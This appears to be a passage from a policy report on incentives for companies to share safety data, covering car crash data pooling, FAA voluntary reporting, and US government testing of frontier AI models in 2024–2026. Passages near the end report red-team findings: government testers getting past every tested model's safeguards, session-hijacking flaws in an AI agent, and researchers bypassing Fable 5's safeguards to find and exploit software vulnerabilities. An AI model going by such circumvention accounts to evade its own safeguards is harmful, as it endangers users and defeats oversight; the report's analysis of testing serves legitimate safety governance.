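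The companies could prevent a voluntary programme by indicating that they wouldn't join, but they had no such power over the mandate, and NHTSA rejected their main requests in 2026. They still had some influence, as NHTSA had amended the order in 2025 partly in response to earlier public comments. It estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319.

A mandate doesn't guarantee honest reports, as Cruise showed. NHTSA compares what companies submit with police reports, news stories and public complaints. An agency checking reports about AI models would have far fewer independent records to use.

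### Pooling data through an intermediary

Carmakers share data through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) without an order or permit requiring them to. They and NHTSA set it up in 2018, modelling it on a similar programme in aviation. The carmakers give their data to MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation that acts as a trusted intermediary.

NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* describes a study released in January 2025. Nine carmakers with about 80% of the US passenger car market supplied data on 98 million vehicles across 168 models, and NHTSA supplied police crash reports from more than a dozen states. MITRE matched the two sets of records to find out how often cars with and without particular safety features crashed. The matching left about 2.1 million vehicles for the analysis.

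MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports on what it calls the largest study of driver assistance to date, which no carmaker could have done with its own records alone. The study found that automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by about half. The reduction rose from 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 to 52% in those from 2021 to 2023, as WardsAuto reports. Systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside cars by only 9%.

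Carmakers get a modest reward for taking part. MITRE gives them combined, anonymous results, and each can compare its own vehicles with the average. The Department of Transportation pays the running costs, so the companies contribute only data and expert staff time. Some of that time goes into the research itself. For example, a General Motors employee and an NHTSA official co-chaired the methods group for PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025).

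The data were also relatively safe to share because the carmakers mainly had to reveal which vehicles had which features, while the government supplied the crash records. Feature data are far less sensitive than the crash recordings that Sandhaus and colleagues' interviewees wanted to protect. PARTS has so far studied driver assistance, and NHTSA hopes to extend it to fully automated systems "one day". If carmakers agree to share data on those systems, that would be much stronger evidence that an intermediary can overcome fears about competitors.

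PARTS also gives companies a great deal of control. NHTSA and each carmaker have one vote, and the partnership acts only if all agree. Any member could therefore block a study it expected to go badly, or leave the partnership. The published results show whether a technology works on average but don't identify the carmaker whose brakes work worst, so a regulator that wanted to order a recall would need other evidence.

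### The value of a privilege and the power to revoke it

The table compares the reward, the cost of refusing and the independent checks in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Reward for sharing | Cost of refusing | Independent check on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving grounds | A title, granted in advance | None | None |
| California permits | Access to the state's roads | Loss of that access | Police, witnesses and other agencies |
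| AV STEP (never began) | An exemption, for those who needed one | Other routes to an exemption remained | Independent assessor |
| Federal crash reports | None | Legal penalties | Police, news reports and complaints |
| PARTS | Comparison with the industry average | Loss of that comparison | Police crash records |

A privilege has to be worth more than what a company could get without sharing its data. A government that offers faster permits or computing time in exchange for AI evaluation data will face the same problem as AV STEP if another agency gives similar benefits unconditionally.

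The reward should also be larger when the data is more sensitive. PARTS obtained useful records for a small reward because the records revealed little about any one company. California obtained more sensitive information, but it controlled access to a market that companies badly wanted to enter.

Few privileges that governments might offer AI developers are as powerful as a road permit. Developers in the United States don't need a federal permit to release a model, so an agency can't stop a release by withdrawing one. It could end a contract or cut off public computing time, but a rich developer could replace either. In exchange for these privileges, governments are more likely to get routine test results than an admission like the one Cruise failed to make.

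## The record of voluntary safety reporting in aviation

People who want AI developers to report failures voluntarily often propose copying US aviation. Pilots, mechanics and airlines tell the authorities about mistakes that others might not have noticed, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, promises to limit how it uses their reports.

The oldest scheme began after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines (Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). NASA and the FAA set one up in April 1976.

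### Four schemes

The FAA now has several voluntary schemes, and these four matter most here.

| Scheme | What the reporter gives | Who receives it | What the reporter gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | An account of an incident or hazard, from a pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker | NASA | Anonymity, and no fine or licence suspension for most accidental violations |
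| Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | An employee's signed account of a safety problem, often their own mistake | A committee from the company, the FAA and usually a union | Corrective action, such as retraining, instead of punishment |
| Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) | Summaries of data that an airline's planes record on normal flights | The FAA | Confidentiality, and a clearer view of the airline's own flying |
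| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) | A company's admission that it broke a safety rule | The FAA | No legal enforcement action |

The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) closely resembles the EPA's Audit Policy. According to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021), a company must report a violation immediately after detecting it and before the FAA learns of it another way. The violation must be accidental, and the company must stop it at once, agree with the FAA on a lasting fix, and later audit that fix.

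ASRS is more generous. The FAA can't use a pilot's report as evidence, which is an ordinary safe harbour. But it also waives the penalty for a pilot who filed a report, even if it learns about the violation from another source, such as radar. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude could face a suspension, but keeps flying if they filed a report. The waiver is therefore a small privilege that depends on supplying data.

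### From a pilot's report to a published lesson

In April 2024, an airline pilot was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when the plane's collision-avoidance system sounded an alert. The system showed a helicopter about 300 feet below, which the pilot never saw and air traffic control hadn't mentioned. The pilot landed safely and reported the incident to ASRS, suggesting better separation between planes and the helicopters that flew along the Potomac. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reproduced the pilot's report.

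Hooey, who directed ASRS, describes how NASA handles such reports. Two specialists read each one within three days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert an organisation that can act on it. By 2021 NASA had sent more than 6,800 alerts and notices. Analysts then look for other reports of the same event, such as one from the controller, and classify what went wrong. The form has space for a telephone number in case the analysts need more details.

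The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA mails this strip back and keeps no record of who filed the report. Analysts also remove by hand any names, companies and other details that could identify the reporter, and make the date and time less precise. The edited report goes into a public database, which people search more than 21,000 times a year. NASA also publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*. The April 2024 report was in the public database when NTSB investigators searched it after the collision.

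That pilot doesn't seem to have broken any rule. Suppose instead that the pilot had accidentally descended below an assigned altitude. The pilot would have ten days to file, counting from the violation or from when the pilot should have become aware of it. That leaves little time to wait and see whether the FAA has noticed. If the FAA later discovered the mistake in radar records, it could still find a violation, but the pilot could show the returned strip as proof of filing and avoid a fine or suspension.

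The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations or mistakes that suggest the pilot isn't competent to fly. It also doesn't cover anyone the FAA has found to have committed another violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are outside the scheme altogether, and NASA instructs people on the form not to report them to it.

### Why NASA receives the reports

NASA can't fine an airline or suspend a pilot. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) argues that this helped pilots trust ASRS. It also notes that a regulator may not want to collect reports that make it look bad. The April 2024 report could have made the FAA look bad, because the FAA runs the air traffic control service that failed to warn the pilot.

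A drawback of anonymity is that investigators can't ask the pilot new questions once NASA has returned the identification strip.

### Protection from public release

ASAP reports contain more information that an airline would want to keep private. For example, a report about straying from a controller's instructions includes the flight number, place, time and altitude. Anyone could ask the FAA for such a report under the Freedom of Information Act. The AI vendors in the GovAI Coalition were worried about this kind of request.

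Congress let the FAA withhold some safety information that people provide voluntarily. The FAA's rules are in Part 193 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Before withholding a particular kind of information, the FAA has to issue an order explaining why releasing it would discourage people from providing it, and why withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties.

The FAA's order *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003) protects employees' reports, the identities of employees and their companies, evidence the company gathers, and the company's statistics. Other agencies can receive the information only if they agree in writing to follow the same rules. The order does not protect reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, and the FAA can pass these reports to the police. The FAA can also publish anonymous summaries to warn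 others of a hazard or explain a change in its rules.

One commenter wanted the FAA to keep its agreements with airlines secret, as well as the data. The FAA refused, because the agreements relaxed enforcement and the public had a right to know on what terms. A government that offered AI developers a privilege could likewise keep the data confidential and publish the terms.

Legal protection didn't immediately bring the FAA much data. Before the order, airlines had refused to let ASAP reports leave their premises, so the FAA's committee member had to read them there. Even afterwards, the FAA didn't expect to keep copies.

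### Pooling airline data

In August 2006, a Comair plane crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, after taking off from the wrong runway. The FAA later searched 5.4 million records and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events. An official told AeroSafety World (*Preventive Fusion*, 2008) that probably no single airline's records would have shown more than one.

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which began in October 2007, is meant to find such patterns before a crash. MITRE is the trusted intermediary, as it is for the carmakers' PARTS programme. In the original design, airlines kept the raw data, and their systems sent MITRE encrypted summaries with identities removed. MITRE combines airline data with radar, weather and airport records, and a board of government and industry representatives decides what to study.

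Its first such study looked at why pilots near several mountain airports were getting alarms warning that they were too close to the ground. The FAA worried that pilots who heard too many of these alarms would become slower to react. FOQA data showed where the alarms went off, and radar showed what the planes had been doing. Analysts found that controllers had told some crews to make sharp turns or descend steeply, and identified possible improvements to both the flight paths and the warning software. An airline looking only at its own data would have seen the alarms but might not have recognised how air traffic control contributed.

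Companies that contribute data to ASIAS can see the pooled results and compare themselves with the industry. Outsiders can't use the confidential data, so access to it works like a privilege that companies receive in exchange for contributing.

However, the rules that reassure companies also keep the data from much of the government. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB can request ASIAS information only about specific US airline accidents. The ASIAS board has to approve each request and review anything the NTSB wants to publish. The Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2021), which audits the FAA, found that the FAA didn't give its own safety inspectors access to national trends from ASIAS.

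### Participation and its effects

These schemes have attracted far more participants than most of the programmes in earlier sections. Wei and Heim report that ASRS has received over two million reports. By 2021, 262 airlines and other operators had ASAP programmes, and 46 had FOQA programmes. ASIAS grew from seven airlines in April 2008 to 45 airlines and more than 200 other organisations in 2024. By 2013 it already covered 95% of US airline operations, according to an audit quoted by the aviation news site AIN (2019).

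The FAA says that voluntary reporting has "significantly contributed" to the safety record of US airlines. In one plausible example, ASAP reports revealed common causes of altitude mistakes, which the FAA says gave it a better basis for changing procedures. But the FAA does not base its claim about the safety record on a comparison between airlines that shared data and similar airlines that didn't, and with 95% of operations covered, there are hardly any airlines left to compare.

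Falling accident rates can't settle the question either. Over the same decades, airlines installed equipment that warns pilots about other aircraft and high ground, and by 2008 a joint government and industry team had introduced 70 other safety measures. Some of these measures may have drawn on voluntary reports, which makes the effects even harder to separate.

Fatal crashes are also too rare for a few years of data to reveal much. A country that averages one every two years has about an 8% chance of going five years without a crash, even if nothing improves. If a reporting scheme halved the risk, that chance would rise to only 29%, so five years without a crash would be weak evidence that the scheme worked.

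Audits of how the FAA used voluntary safety reports have often been critical. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) found that ASAP was highly beneficial to airlines but much less useful to the FAA. The FAA's quarterly summaries generally gave the number of reports without describing the problems, and nobody analysed them for national trends. The same problems and proposed fixes kept appearing quarter after quarter. The FAA blamed a lack of funding and airlines' worries about confidentiality. Confidentiality rules also stopped the auditors from seeing the airlines' data.

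A later audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program*, found that companies' disclosures met VDRP's requirements better than before. But the FAA often didn't know the underlying causes of the violations, partly because it didn't require airlines to identify or document them. The FAA was therefore waiving penalties without getting the information that would be most useful to other airlines. ASIAS has been slow to move from studying known risks to predicting new ones. HSToday reports that in 2021 the FAA didn't expect to finish adding predictive tools until 2025.

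### When pilots stopped reporting

ASAP requires airlines, pilots and the FAA to agree on what counts as punishment, and in the late 2000s they often disagreed. Delta's pilots left the programme in December 2006 and returned in January 2009 at the FAA's urging. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways also left because of disputes over how their companies treated people who filed reports. By May 2009, US Airways had restored its programme and American was restoring its own.

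Many pilots regarded extra flight tests or simulator training as punishment, although the FAA considered them legitimate ways to fix a problem. Pilots and airlines also disagreed about whether a company could discipline a pilot for a reported mistake if it had learned about the mistake without using the report. The FAA could promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but that didn't settle what the pilot's employer could do.

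Other people thought ASAP was too lenient. In January 2006, a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked for ASAP to cover the accident, and the committee agreed. The FAA's representative on the committee, who had once flown for the same airline, later told the airline about another FAA inspector's confidential complaint about the decision. The pilots received warning letters.

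The inspector general objected that the FAA and the NTSB investigate accidents anyway, so accepting one into ASAP was unlikely to reveal anything important.

### Warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The collision happened nine months after the pilot's ASRS report about a helicopter near the same airport.

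There had been many other warnings. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 ASAP reports about close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. Radar data from October 2021 to December 2024 show 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

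The NTSB concluded that organisations had too little access to these data and made too little use of them. Analyses for ASIAS and the FAA's air traffic service combined all the traffic at each airport, which hid the danger from helicopters. Reagan National ranked only 114th of 257 airports, below the national average, for how often collision-avoidance systems instructed pilots to take evasive action. But these systems don't give such instructions close to the ground, where planes are about to land. They can still give milder alerts there, though about half the airliners using the airport didn't record those for FOQA.

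The airline whose plane crashed, PSA, took part in ASIAS and reviewed its data every month, but new data took three to six months to appear. PSA also couldn't see the FAA's radar data on how close aircraft had come to each other. The Army wasn't in ASIAS, and it didn't monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. It had a voluntary tool for reporting near misses, but a search covering more than five years found no reports from around the airport. The tool didn't offer immunity, which might have discouraged pilots from using it, but Army personnel told investigators that they felt comfortable raising safety concerns. The pilots interviewed didn't explain why they hadn't used the tool.

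The danger was less obvious at the time than it may seem now. The 85 ASAP reports were about 0.5% of those filed about the airport, and many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine, with one pilot watching the other aircraft and keeping clear. But a group of controllers at the airport had recognised the risk. After a near miss in 2013, they proposed moving or removing the helicopter route next to the airport, and they later suggested marking danger areas on pilots' charts. The FAA didn't adopt either proposal.

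ASIAS could gather scattered warnings like those that preceded the Lexington crash, but before this collision the FAA already had the warnings and didn't act on them. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of these encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. Some helicopter operators hadn't known that their aircraft were triggering alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

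The case is strong evidence that collecting reports isn't enough, but weak evidence about how well voluntary reporting works overall, because investigators study the crashes that happen and nobody can count those that reports prevented.

### Would the model work for AI?

Aviation's incentives don't transfer easily to AI. A pilot needs a licence to work, so a promise not to suspend it is valuable. AI engineers don't need a licence, so a government has no equivalent penalty to waive. It would have to offer something to their employer or protect the engineers from retaliation. ASAP also relies on unions to represent employees, and Wei and Heim point out that the AI industry has almost none.

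Voluntary reports in aviation also supplement mandatory ones. Airlines have to report serious accidents, and controllers have to report when aircraft get too close together. The voluntary schemes can therefore concentrate on smaller mistakes and near misses. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Without a mandate, developers might report only minor faults to a voluntary scheme.

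People in aviation largely agree on what to report, which helps voluntary reporting work. The FAA's definition of a near midair collision includes two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other, although the Washington investigation showed that the agency lacked a standard measure for less extreme encounters. There is no similar consensus on what counts as an AI incident. If a model gives a user dangerous instructions that the user ignores, one developer might call it a near miss and another an ordinary error.

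Airlines also have more reason than AI developers to help each other. A crash can make passengers nervous about flying with any airline, and competitors use the same airports and often the same aircraft. AI developers may share an interest in preventing a disaster that would turn the public against them. But competitors can use a report about a dangerous ability to judge how advanced an AI system is, as in Ding's model, and Wei and Heim expect competition to discourage sharing.

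Copying the design of aviation's scheme doesn't guarantee participation. The railways' Confidential Close Call Reporting System also uses NASA to receive reports, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, according to GAO figures cited by Wei and Heim. Some left because they thought it was ineffective. The figure counts a small local railway the same as a national freight company, so it may understate how much of the industry took part, but it is still far from the near-universal participation of airlines.

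### Proposals for AI incident reporting

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and pesticides. They found that a reporting system rarely succeeds at both helping an industry learn and punishing those responsible, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report. They suggest that AI may need a separate system for each purpose. In the industries they studied, companies usually have to report serious harm, while near misses are more often reported voluntarily.

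There is also evidence that the wording of a mandate matters. Some US states had let companies avoid reporting a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted, even if the thief also took the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-developed reporting systems, so their study is better at showing how such systems differ than whether reporting makes an industry safer. They call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting but doubt that it suits AI. Besides competition and the lack of unions, they worry that an AI agency that copied the FAA's close collaboration with industry could end up with regulatory capture.

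*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that Congress create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and doesn't regulate AI companies. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report harms, security breaches and dangerous abilities, and could ask NIST to keep their identities secret. The paper estimates that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

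Contributors that let NIST share anonymous versions of their reports might get earlier or more complete access to other contributors' reports. This exchange would be modest, much like the one in ASIAS, and would probably appeal most to smaller developers, which see fewer incidents themselves. A leading developer might learn little from its competitors' reports and give away more than it received.

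The hub's protection against punishment is also less definite than the FAA's. Croxton and colleagues suggest that its staff could share incidents with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can sue companies, while taking unspecified steps to "minimize retribution". The FAA tells pilots in advance which reports it will not use against them. A developer's lawyers would probably want an equally clear rule before they let the company report a serious failure.

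## Government testing agreements with AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US government test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. No federal law required them to. For almost two years, the government seems to have given very little in return. In June 2026, it restricted the newest models of two of these companies within two weeks, and since then it has been much harder to tell how voluntary the testing is.

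### What each side promised

The public record of the terms consists mostly of two government announcements. The earlier one, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, covers the memorandums of understanding that OpenAI and Anthropic each signed in August 2024 with the agency that later became CAISI. The companies would provide major new models before and after public release, and the two sides would jointly research how to measure dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. In return, the agency planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement does not mention money, computing time, contracts or lighter regulation.

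By May 2026, the Trump administration had renegotiated both agreements. A spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were working under updated memorandums, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The government has not explained the changes beyond saying that the new versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agency's stated purpose has shifted from advancing "the science of AI safety" in 2024 to aims that, in 2026, included understanding national security risks and the state of international competition in AI.

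NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, gives more detail about how testing works. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, including some of unreleased advanced models.

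This is much more sensitive than anything carmakers share through PARTS, and developers gave it for a similarly modest return. One likely reason is that CAISI had no power to fine a developer or block a release, so telling it about a problem seemed fairly safe. NASA's lack of power over pilots helped aviation's reporting system in the same way. CAISI could also run classified tests that a developer could not easily arrange itself.

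The number of evaluations is a poor measure of how much the government learned, because a few days of questioning a finished model and a month with a version without safeguards would each count as one.

### UK AISI

British law does not require developers to give UK AISI their models either, but the agency can offer them more expertise than CAISI can. CAISI's $10 million annual budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A larger budget does not guarantee long access to a model, however, and UK AISI's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was short.

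In late 2024, the British and American agencies jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They published their findings on each model a few weeks after its release. This timing protects the developer from bad publicity on launch day, but customers can't use the findings to decide whether to wait before using the model.

UK AISI has since published results that don't identify companies. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also compared two unnamed models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a general method of getting past the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later one. Ministers can learn from these results that safeguards are improving but still fail, but because the systems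 aren't named, a hospital can't use the results to choose the safer of two.

### What the tests changed

The best-documented fixes date from 2025. In September, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that month that testers from the two agencies had found ways around its filters for dangerous requests, and that it had redesigned part of its safeguards as a result.

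Both accounts come from the companies, which have a strong incentive to publicise problems they have solved. Still, the flaw in ChatGPT Agent was specific and serious, and OpenAI would have gained little by inventing it. These cases show that government testers can find problems that a leading developer has missed.

Most of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations have had no visible result. The tests may have found nothing, or the developers may have quietly fixed the problems or ignored them. CAISI did publish an evaluation of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it didn't need an agreement for that because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. In 2026 the agency stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

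### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that added a second route for government testing. The order, which followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April, gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

A classified set of tests measures how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects secret government systems, uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under a separate voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the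 partners get early access so they can better secure critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids.

The government's 30 days with a model come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If the government received a model on September 1, partners might receive it on October 1 and the public some weeks later. A developer racing its competitors cares more about the total wait than about the government's share of it.

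The order addresses developers' fear of leaks by requiring "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, and how officials may use and disclose what they receive. It leaves the details to the framework. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need a separate contract or another law to sue under. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, advised developers to examine the terms carefully before joining.

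Because the threshold is classified, a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks, and asking means telling the government about an unreleased product. Outside experts also can't point out flaws in tests they can't see. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a published hacking test could show adversaries what the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. These reasons apply much less to the rules for handling a company's model.

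The order is also narrow because it covers models based only on their hacking ability. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might not qualify, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Under a final clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ropes & Gray warned that companies could come to be expected to take part anyway, because those that stayed out might face informal pressure once their competitors had joined.

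### Two restricted releases

Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a much stronger power when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released these two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations working on cyber defence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm called the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

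Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order therefore worked as a recall, although the government had no general power to recall a model.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models, including competitors', found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had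 found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a product over something people could do with older models, but if the administration is right, Anthropic had mistakenly released a powerful hacking tool to the public. An independent test of the workaround on several models could settle most of the dispute, but neither side has published one.

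Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. The company says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

This case led to both a fix and a long interruption. Amazon found the problem and CAISI's role was to check the solution, so the case isn't a clear success for government testing.

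While Anthropic's case was still unresolved, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on June 26 but objected publicly. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

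CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, thirteen days after the limited release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He did not describe the changes, so the delay is the only result outsiders can confirm, and the changes may have been important repairs to the safeguards or small adjustments to the launch plan.

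Officials have given conflicting accounts of the government's role in model releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later, a White House official denied having given OpenAI approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Scoop*, July 8, 2026), adding that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. This accurately describes the June 2 order but is hard to reconcile with the licence Anthropic had needed a few weeks earlier.

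### The unpublished framework

The administration says it finished the voluntary framework by its deadline in early August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials went through the final version with a wider group of companies on August 4. The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The administration declined to publish the framework, even though the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

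Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026), the framework covers only closed models, which the public can't download and run. A covered model must have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the review, the government would store the model in a high-security facility, limit which employees could use it, and log who did.

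Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to their final form. Testing these models produces results more relevant to what the public will receive, and developers don't have to expose early experiments. However, it leaves less time for changes. Testers who find a deep flaw in a nearly finished model can realistically ask for a better filter or a delay, but hardly for a different training method.

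Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but argued that the public should know the standards and procedures, partly because Congress was writing its own rules. They also warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could distort the market and lead to regulatory capture.

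Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes a similar argument and notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. The exclusion of open models complicates the complaint, because developers outside the review avoid a process that can delay their products. The framework reportedly also says that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. The disadvantage is greater for a small company building a closed model, which has to guess whether it will be covered and what officials will want, while Google can plan its launch around the answers. Early access to covered models may also be an advantage, because a bank or security company that becomes a trusted partner gets better tools before its competitors.

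The White House could publish the framework while protecting the tests and the companies' models, much as the FAA published its agreements with airlines but not their safety reports.

The administration's AI testing framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether developers could share models with foreign governments. That question matters to UK AISI, whose access depends on the same companies. In September, the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for documents about the framework. The administration then declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

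### Is anything withheld from a developer that refuses?

The table applies the test for an exchange to the American arrangements, using their published terms and what insiders have reported.

| Arrangement | What the developer gives | What the government gives | What a developer loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 agreements | Major new models, before and after release | Suggested safety improvements and joint research | The suggestions and research |
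| May 2026 agreements | The same, often with weaker safeguards | The same, plus classified testing | The same, plus classified testing |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Covered models, up to 30 days before partners get them | An early decision on whether a model is covered, and a say in who gets it first | Officially, only these benefits |
| Anthropic's promises of June 2026 | Earlier access, staff, threat reports and computing power | Nothing specified | Unknown |

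The CAISI agreements are exchanges only in a limited sense. The agency can't advise a developer about an unreleased model it hasn't seen, so a developer that refuses access gets no advice on that model. There is no sign that CAISI threatened to withhold advice in order to get better access.

Developers probably had other reasons to take part. A company that works with government testers can tell customers and journalists about it, and may hope that visible cooperation will make new laws seem less urgent. But if Congress decides against a law, every developer benefits, including those that refused to take part. The hope of avoiding regulation therefore gives the industry as a whole a reason to cooperate, but gives any one company only a weak reason to share its secrets.

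Developers have had a stronger reason to cooperate since June 2026, when the Commerce Department showed that it could force a model off the market. This could raise M, the cost of refusing in the participation condition. If a new model earns $10 million a day and refusing testing makes a 19-day suspension 50 percentage points more likely, M is $95 million. The careless developer that needed a privilege worth $205 million when refusing cost nothing would then accept one worth $110 million.

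The calculation depends on the 50 points, a number Anthropic's case does not support. By its own account, Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and had spent the previous ten weeks helping officials develop the approach in the June 2 order. If developers that cooperate are just as likely to have their models restricted as those that don't, M is zero and the government gets no data from the threat. The threat could also discourage cooperation, because officials who test a model are more likely to find a reason to restrict it.

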